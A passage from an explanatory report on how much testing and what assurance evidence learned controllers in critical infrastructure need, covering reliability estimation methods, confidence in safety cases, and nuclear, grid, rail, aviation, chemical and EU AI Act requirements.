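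A monitor with simple, fixed rules avoids part of this problem because engineers can verify the rules directly. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor for a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. If the dose rate exceeds a first limit, the robot slows down. Above a second limit, it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. In both modes it ignores commands from its operator or navigation system, so neither can override the safety response.

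Their framework also links monitors to the assurance case. If readings during operation violate an assumption behind a claim, the software marks that claim as open again until engineers review it or supply new evidence. So far they have implemented only the part that applies before deployment.

Narrowing the ODD reduces the testing needed in two ways. Halving the range of each of five inputs leaves one cell in 32 to visit. If the controller also faces a tenth as many demands per year, its failure probability per demand can be ten times higher for the same yearly risk, so it needs a tenth as many random tests. In another of their examples, Werling and colleagues recommend dropping automatic lane changes because the required failure rate looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors. The system must still recognise when it is about to leave its ODD. In heavy rain, for example, the car can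 slow down, ask the driver to take over or stop safely.

Staged deployment limits how many demands depend on the claim. Suppose the grid operator accepts a 5% chance of a failure during a pilot with 100 demands. The failure probability per demand can then be as high as 5 × 10^-4, and showing this takes 6,000 tests. Deploying the controller across the whole network, with 10,000 demands, would require 600,000 tests for the same 5% chance.

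The pilot's 100 demands add almost nothing to that count, so a successful pilot does not justify wider use by itself. The pilot is more useful for checking whether real demands resemble the simulated ones. Before the pilot, the operator can safely let the network compute commands without carrying them out. But those commands don't affect the next readings, so this stage cannot reveal errors that build up in the control loop.

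### Adding up failures cell by cell

In the grid case, random tests give the failure rate, and a separate count of combinations gives the coverage. Dong and colleagues combine the two in a reliability model that extends the one Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*. Their model applies to networks that sort inputs into classes, such as the underwater robot's object detector. A controller that chooses from a short list of commands is similar.

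The model calculates the failure probability from the operational profile as usual, but uses small cells of the input space instead of situations. In real use, an input falls in cell *i* with probability π_i, and the network errs on a fraction f_i of the inputs in that cell.

The method has four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two data points that belong to different classes, and make the cells smaller than that. Each cell should then have only one right answer.
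2. Estimate the probability of each cell by placing a smooth bump on every data point and adding up the bumps.
3. Run the network on random inputs in each cell and count the errors.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

In the main example, the inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1, and the network sorts them into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest points of different classes were about 0.004 apart, so the square was divided into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. The estimated failure probability was 0.49%. Treating all cells as equally likely gave 0.30%, because the network made most of its errors near the middle of the square, where inputs were most common.

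The researchers applied the method to two more artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense:

| Dataset | Cells | Errors on ordinary test data | Estimate from the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |

Dong and colleagues interpret the lower estimates as a sign that the networks are robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But if the test data represent real use, the error rate on them is a direct estimate of the failure probability, so the two figures should roughly agree.

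The gap probably comes from how the method treats empty cells. When a cell contains no data point, the method assumes the network's most common answer there is correct, so if the network is wrong throughout the cell, the method counts no errors. This would also explain why the gap is nearly tenfold for the sparse data but only 1.5-fold for the dense data. An estimate like this should not replace ordinary random tests in a safety case, especially when it is lower than the estimate from those tests.

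The uncertainty range is also too narrow. For the main example, the method gives an upper limit of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The method assumes that errors in the cell estimates are independent, so they nearly cancel out over 62,500 cells. But an error in the assumed profile or in the rule for empty cells would affect many cells in the same direction.

### From cells to images

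An image has far too many pixels for a grid. The underwater robot's images have 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 inputs. Dong and colleagues therefore compress every image into a latent space with eight variables and estimate the operational profile there. They then pick a limited number of images at random, generate small variations of each in pixel space and measure how often the network errs. Errors among such variations can be rare, so they use multilevel splitting to estimate their frequency. If *w_i* is the estimated probability density at image *i*, the result for *k* images is

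$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i f_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i} .$$

This makes the calculation feasible but adds assumptions. The eight variables have to capture every difference that matters in use. The method also treats the choice of images as the only important source of error, as if the estimates of *w_i* and *f_i* were exact. The tests stay close to images already in the dataset, so they cannot reveal failures in kinds of scene that nobody recorded.

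The weights also count the frequency of images twice. The method assumes that the dataset represents real use, so common images already appear in it more often than rare ones, and it then weights each image by its density. Suppose 90 of 100 images are of a common type that the network always handles correctly, and the other ten are of a rare type on which it fails 10% of the time. The true failure probability is 1%, which a plain average over the images would give. If the common type has nine times the density of the rare one, the formula gives 0.12%.

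Dong and colleagues discuss most of their assumptions openly and list the open problems, such as learning an operational profile from sparse data and finding the right answer for an unlabelled input. They also tested the method on a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Training the robot's network to resist small image changes lowered its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can make the network less reliable overall.

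Xingyu Zhao, a co-author of both papers, has since worked with Salako on doubts about whether tests are independent, and with other colleagues on how far simulated tests can support claims about real roads. BMW's framework also weights failures by how often situations occur, but it describes each situation by a few physical factors, such as speed and angle, instead of by pixels. In one example, Werling and colleagues fit a Gaussian copula to four such factors using customers' driving data. This avoids the latent space, but a Gaussian copula leaves out the clustering of extremes that greatly raised the truss's failure probability.

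### Can the argument itself have a number?

A failure probability describes the system. Specialists disagree about whether an assessor should also state a numerical confidence in the argument, such as 90% confidence that the whole case is right. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) explains how the two can occur together, as in "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines" (99.9%). This is the same kind of claim as the one about the grid network.

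*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues for expressing confidence as a probability in safety cases for the most advanced AI models. When a case concludes that a risk is acceptable, the decision-maker is still left wondering how likely that conclusion is to be true. Stating that probability can help developers find the doubts that matter most and decide when they have done enough work.

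Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give working safety engineers trustworthy results. Proponents usually present an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, rather than running controlled experiments or studying past systems. *Safe AI* (2022) reports that several well-known techniques can give implausible results, and argues that relying on them in safety engineering is unjustified without strong evidence that they work.

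A poor technique for calculating confidence in a case could mislead. If a case rests on 20 essential claims, and an assessor is 99% sure of 19 but knows that the last is false, the case has failed. A technique that averaged the figures would still give 94% confidence.

Some defenders use a more cautious calculation. In slides for NCC Group (2024), a security company, Robin Bloomfield lists a "conservative sum of doubts" among the ways to combine confidence. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the grid case's five claims, the doubts add up to 25%, so confidence in the top claim is at least 75%. This holds however the doubts depend on one another. In the case with one false claim, the method correctly gives a minimum confidence of zero.

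Adding up doubts does not answer the objection that the figures being added may be guesses. Test results can support a number for the network's failure rate, but a figure of 95% for the completeness of the ODD is an expert's opinion. Bloomfield's slides present the result as a way to explore assessments and trade-offs, not as a verdict. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) likewise argue in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case.

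*Safe AI* mentions an alternative called eliminative induction, in which engineers list the reasons to doubt a claim and remove them one by one. This avoids invented probabilities, but engineers who have removed nine of ten doubts may still be left with the most serious one.

Rough numbers are most useful for deciding what to do next. Suppose an assessor of the grid case has 5% doubt about the network's failure rate and 20% doubt that the network and the relay fail from separate causes. Raising the confidence level of the tests from 95% to 99% takes about 1,600 more tests and removes roughly four percentage points of doubt. Giving the relay its own sensor could remove much more. The sensor would still be the better choice if the 20% estimate should have been 10% or 40%, but an error of that size could change a verdict that required 75% confidence in the whole case.

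## What do regulators and operators of critical infrastructure require?

An assurance case has to convince someone outside the team that wrote it, usually a safety regulator. No regulator of nuclear plants, power grids, railways or aircraft appears to have set the number of tests that a learned controller must pass. Most expect the operator or manufacturer to propose how much evidence to provide, and the regulator then judges the proposal.

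| Sector | Fixed amount of testing? | Who judges the evidence? | Does the learned part act alone? | Full assurance case public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | No | The operator writes the safety case, and the national regulator assesses it | No. In a 2026 trial, the reactor's own safety system could always override it | None known, only mock and partial examples |
| Electricity grids | No, but planners must simulate listed equipment failures | Grid operators, under reliability bodies | Mostly simulations so far, and protective relays stay separate | None known |
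| Railways | A maximum failure rate for some functions, but no number of tests | An independent assessor and the safety authority | Train protection limits speed but cannot see obstacles | None known for trains in service |
| Aviation | The whole ODD, to an unspecified level | The certification authority | European guidance so far assumes that a person is involved | None known |
| Chemical plants | No, but a limit on the reliability a company may claim | The plant's operator, under national safety law | A separate safety system can shut the plant down | None known |

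### Nuclear principles

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They state that the document is neither a requirement nor guidance. Approval of a system in one country does not guarantee its approval in the others.

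The regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how autonomously the system acts. A learned reactor controller belongs in the most demanding group, because nobody has time to check each command before the plant carries it out. In this group, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the harm if it fails.

CNSC, ONR and NRC argue that most AI systems are too complex for tests to give significant assurance of safety, and that no method currently exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability. The second claim is too strong if taken literally, because enough representative, independent passed tests can put an upper limit on a fixed controller's failure probability, regardless of how it works internally.

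But those conditions are hard to meet in a nuclear plant. The most serious faults are so rare that nobody has good records of how often they occur or what the sensors read during them, so a tester cannot sample these faults in the right proportions. The regulators also point out that some AI systems keep changing in service, which can quickly make earlier test results obsolete.

They therefore advise operators to rely on the design of the system around the AI. Conventional software can restrict the inputs that reach the AI and the commands that leave it. A separate system, as simple as possible, can prevent harm if the AI fails.

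An AI system can also raise the risk without controlling anything. In the regulators' example, a program analyses maintenance data and recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which shuts down the reactor and places more demands on its protection system. If that system fails on one demand in 100,000 and demands rise from one a year to three, the yearly chance of a failure triples, although tests of the protection system would give the same results as before.

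Reusing a network in a new place causes a similar problem. An operator might train a network to spot fires in camera images of an auxiliary building and then want to install it in a room full of safety equipment. The original tests did not cover conditions in the new room, so the operator needs new evidence even if the network has not changed.

### Nuclear guidance since 2024

British nuclear law sets goals and leaves the methods to the operator, who writes and owns the safety case, as ONR explains in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). The operator must reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking every further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

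A fixed quota of tests would not fit that rule. If another 30,000 simulated runs took a few hours of computing, an operator would struggle to justify skipping them, but a second year of trials in a working plant might be disproportionate.

ONR has discussed two proposals with nuclear companies and other regulators, and reports the results in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026). Both proposals use learned networks to interpret camera images, and neither is a controller. ONR found no fundamental reason why they would conflict with existing rules, but says this is not a formal regulatory position. It acknowledges that specialists may not agree on how to assure AI, so operators may need extra protective measures during commissioning and early operation, until they understand the risks better.

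The safety consultancy Adelard has written two research reports for ONR, one of which is a route map for regulating AI. Adelard treats the AI as part of a wider system of people, data, equipment and management. On this view, test results for the network alone are not enough to determine whether the plant is safe.

In the United States, the NRC has reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides. On a page about its preparations, the NRC reports that the existing framework is generally sufficient for AI but needs clarification in some areas. (The agency now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI, because of an executive order of September 2026, as it explains on its page *Super Intelligence*.)

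The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that the guides on safety-related software were adequate for AI, but that developers may need complementary guidance. Test coverage is an obvious subject for that guidance, since code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network.

Kuhn told an NRC workshop that measures of test adequacy must consider both combinations and sequences of inputs, though this was advice rather than an NRC rule. Sequences add many more cases. Ten kinds of plant event form 120 different groups of three, or 720 if the order of events counts.

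### The power-control test at Purdue

In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory announced that computers in Idaho had adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power research and teaching reactor at Purdue University in Indiana (*Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, 2026). The system calculated how to move an auxiliary control rod and sent the commands through a cloud service in Virginia, and nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand.

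The team first used an ordinary digital control loop, then made it more autonomous with a model trained by reinforcement learning. Idaho National Laboratory does not specify whether the model set the rod movements directly or only adjusted the loop that did.

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same rod. It holds indium foils in a sealed plastic container, and a motor moves it in the reactor pool. Moving it has only a small effect on the chain reaction. The equipment that drives it is separate from the three main control rods and their control system, which can send data out but cannot receive commands from the experiment.

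This separation greatly simplifies the safety argument. PUR-1's control system handles more than 2,000 parameters, far too many to test on a grid. But if the learned program can only move one weak rod within a limited range, engineers can analyse that rod's worst movements, including fast and repeated ones, without knowing which combination of readings would cause them.

Good performance still requires data. Theos and colleagues trained fast approximate models on detailed simulations in which they changed the control rods' heights in steps of 0.1 centimetres. A complete grid at that spacing would be impractical to simulate. Even ten centimetres of travel gives each of the three main rods 101 possible heights, or about a million combinations in total. One neutron simulation takes about two hours on a computing cluster, so running them all one after another would take 235 years.

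The team chose its own targets, including an overall accuracy above 90% and forecasts ten seconds ahead. These targets are reasonable for an experiment that cannot override the reactor's protection, but meeting them would not support a claim that a controller fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000.

Tests of a remote controller also have to include conditions that tests of a local one would not, such as late or missing messages. Theos and colleagues measured an average delay of about 390 milliseconds for sending up to 2,000 signals securely, where the limit for the whole loop was one second. A safety claim would depend more on the rare long delays than on the average.

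A separately funded Purdue project combines learned predictions with fixed limits. In slides for a US microreactor programme, Chatzidakis (2026) describes how the system chooses an action:

1. A learned classifier identifies the reactor's state, such as startup or constant power.
2. Fixed rules limit the actions that the system may consider.
3. A neural network predicts what would happen after each remaining action.
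4. A scoring program rules out actions that would exceed a safety limit and picks the best of the rest.

The scoring program that makes the final check relies on the network's prediction, so it can approve a dangerous action that the network wrongly predicts is safe. Only the fixed rules and the reactor's own safety system then remain to prevent harm. Chatzidakis notes that a shortage of data from abnormal states can limit how well learned programs detect cyberattacks. The same shortage would affect predictions of how the reactor behaves during a fault.

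### Public nuclear safety cases

Chris Ritter of Idaho National Laboratory credits the safety case with making the Purdue test possible. The announcement doesn't include the safety case or the number of test runs, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how reliable the learned model was.

The public examples come from exercises. An OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project developed a mock safety case for AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). Regulators and companies can use such an exercise to find out where they disagree, but no plant depends on the result.

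Abeywickrama and colleagues have published part of an assurance case for their radiation-measuring robot and compared it with the 2024 principles. Their evidence concerns fixed rules, such as visiting four points in the right order and ending the mission when the battery runs low, so it does not show how to make an assurance case for a learned controller.

Their method does address evidence that goes out of date. Engineers record the estimated cost of renewing the evidence for each claim, and they can set a minimum confidence, such as 95%, below which they reopen the claim. After a software update, they identify the affected claims and decide which evidence to renew first, based on cost and importance for safety. Renewing the evidence for a retrained neural network could mean repeating most of the tests.

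### Electricity

Electricity rules already require a form of region coverage, but for the grid rather than for a controller. The North American planning standard TPL-001 lists the kinds of equipment failure that planners must simulate, from the loss of a single line or generator to certain combinations of failures. European grid operators must also check that the system would survive the failures on an agreed list.

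For a grid with 200 lines, checking every single-line failure under 10,000 patterns of demand and generation takes 2 million simulations, and checking every pair of failures adds another 199 million. A learned controller has to be part of each simulation, because its commands affect whether the grid recovers.

These lists are a sensible starting point for testing a learned controller, but they were not written for one. Such a controller may fail on an unusual combination of readings even when all the equipment is working. No reliability body appears to have set a number of random tests or a coverage level that would address such failures.

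Most published work on learned grid control uses simulated grids, such as those in *PowerZooJax* and *RL2Grid*. Grid operators use learned programs to forecast demand and wind power, but a person or a conventional program then decides what to do with the forecast. No public assurance case appears to exist for a learned program that directly controls a transmission grid. If an operator installed such a program, existing protective relays could still disconnect equipment, but disconnecting too much can itself cause a blackout.

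### Railways

European rail law, under Regulation 402/2013 as amended in 2015, limits how often some technical functions may fail. The strictest limit is one failure in a billion operating hours, for functions whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident. The limit is one in ten million hours if the accident would typically kill only a very small number of people. Once a function meets its limit, the railway does not have to reduce that risk further.

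The regulation does not specify how many tests are needed to demonstrate these rates. By the 3/*p* rule, demonstrating the stricter one would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342 years for 1,000 trains running day and night. The railway therefore needs other evidence, such as the design of the equipment and how engineers developed it, to persuade the independent assessment body that reviews how the railway has managed the risk.

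For obstacle detection, the required number of tests depends on how often obstacles appear. Suppose a dangerous obstacle is on the track once in 10,000 operating hours, and the railway accepts one resulting collision in ten million hours. The detector can then miss one obstacle in 1,000, and showing this takes about 3,000 representative encounters without a miss. Making those encounters representative is difficult because real ones are so rare.

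Many driverless metros keep people off the track with fences, tunnels and platform doors. On an open line, a conventional train protection system enforces signals and speed limits but cannot detect a person on the track. A learned detector would therefore have no conventional backup for its main task unless the builder added one.

Wiesbrock proposes that a railway include its probabilistic model of the ODD and the required detection reliability in its contract with the supplier. Testers independent of the developer would then draw their tests from the model.

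This is a research proposal, and no rail authority appears to require it. The German research project safe.trAIn has also worked on the safety argument for learned perception in driverless regional trains. No complete assurance case for learned obstacle detection on a train in passenger service appears to be public.

### Aviation

Aviation has the most explicit demand for coverage. EASA's guidance includes an anticipated means of compliance, DM-08, which Stefani and colleagues quote as requiring "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". (A means of compliance is a method the regulator accepts for meeting one of its objectives.) The coverage must be as complete and representative as necessary, but how an applicant should demonstrate this has not been determined.

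EASA suggests dividing the space of operating conditions into boxes, as ForMuLA did, then checking how much data each box contains and how stable the network is there. Stefani and colleagues count coverage as sufficient only when every relevant cell contains a test, so one empty cell among the 76,416 in their VerticalCAS study would make coverage insufficient.

That criterion is clear but stricter than EASA's wording. An applicant could argue that the "necessary" level is lower where a failure would be harmless, or that one test per cell is too few where the network's advice changes abruptly. An applicant who tests every cell once also needs a second, representative set of tests or a way to weight the results.

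EASA's guidance is a concept paper rather than binding law. Its 2024 edition covers AI that assists a person or works in a team with one, but not systems that act without human oversight. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. Until binding rules specify a level of test coverage, applicants have to agree on one with EASA case by case.

No full assurance case for a certified learned flight controller appears to be public. Published work on collision avoidance addresses parts of such a case, such as input coverage and agreement with a reference table.

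### Chemical plants

Learned control has gone further in the chemical industry. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR announced that a controller trained by reinforcement learning had run a distillation process at a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. Conventional automatic control had not worked for this process, so experienced staff had adjusted the valves by hand. In 2023, Yokogawa announced that the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, had adopted the controller for regular use.

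A 35-day run is 840 hours. Even if each hour counted as an independent test, the run would rule out only failure rates above about one in 280 hours. The safety case therefore has to rest mainly on other evidence and on the plant's protection. Neither company appears to have published a full assurance case.

A company can still use such a controller under IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, because the standard distinguishes the ordinary control system from the safety system that shuts the plant down. The company must assume that the control system fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless it develops that system to the standard's stricter requirements.

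Random testing would have to run for 300,000 hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate. Further tests might improve production, but the company could not use them to claim a lower rate. The safety system has to provide the rest of the protection, and engineers can test it separately because it usually follows simple rules.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

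The Act may not count every learned grid controller as a safety component. Its introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. A voltage controller that the grid depends on does not fit that description, but it could still meet the general definition of a safety component because its failure might endanger people.

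Providers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting where the system will operate. A neural network for a power grid in mountains with heavy snow would need data on those conditions, even if it had performed well elsewhere.

The Act requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set themselves in advance. A provider that set the threshold at a failure probability of 10^-2 instead of 10^-4 would need about a hundredth as many passed tests, but would have to argue that the threshold suits the intended use.

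For critical infrastructure, the provider also assesses its own compliance and needs no outside approval first. Authorities can investigate and demand the documentation, but the Act does not require the provider to publish it, so the Act is unlikely to produce public assurance cases.

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and intervene. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but does not require a separate conventional protection system. Aircraft and trains mostly fall under their own sectors' laws. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain new rules under those laws.

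As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027. A provider should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

### Guidance on operational technology

Operational technology is the equipment and software that run physical processes, for example by controlling pumps, turbines and switches. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to build in fail-safes so that critical processes can continue if the AI fails.

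The agencies do not set a number of tests or a coverage level, and they leave the operator to judge whether the system is ready. Their advice does imply that operators need to test the handover to a fallback from the abnormal states in which a failing controller may leave the plant, because a fallback that works during normal operation may not work from those states.
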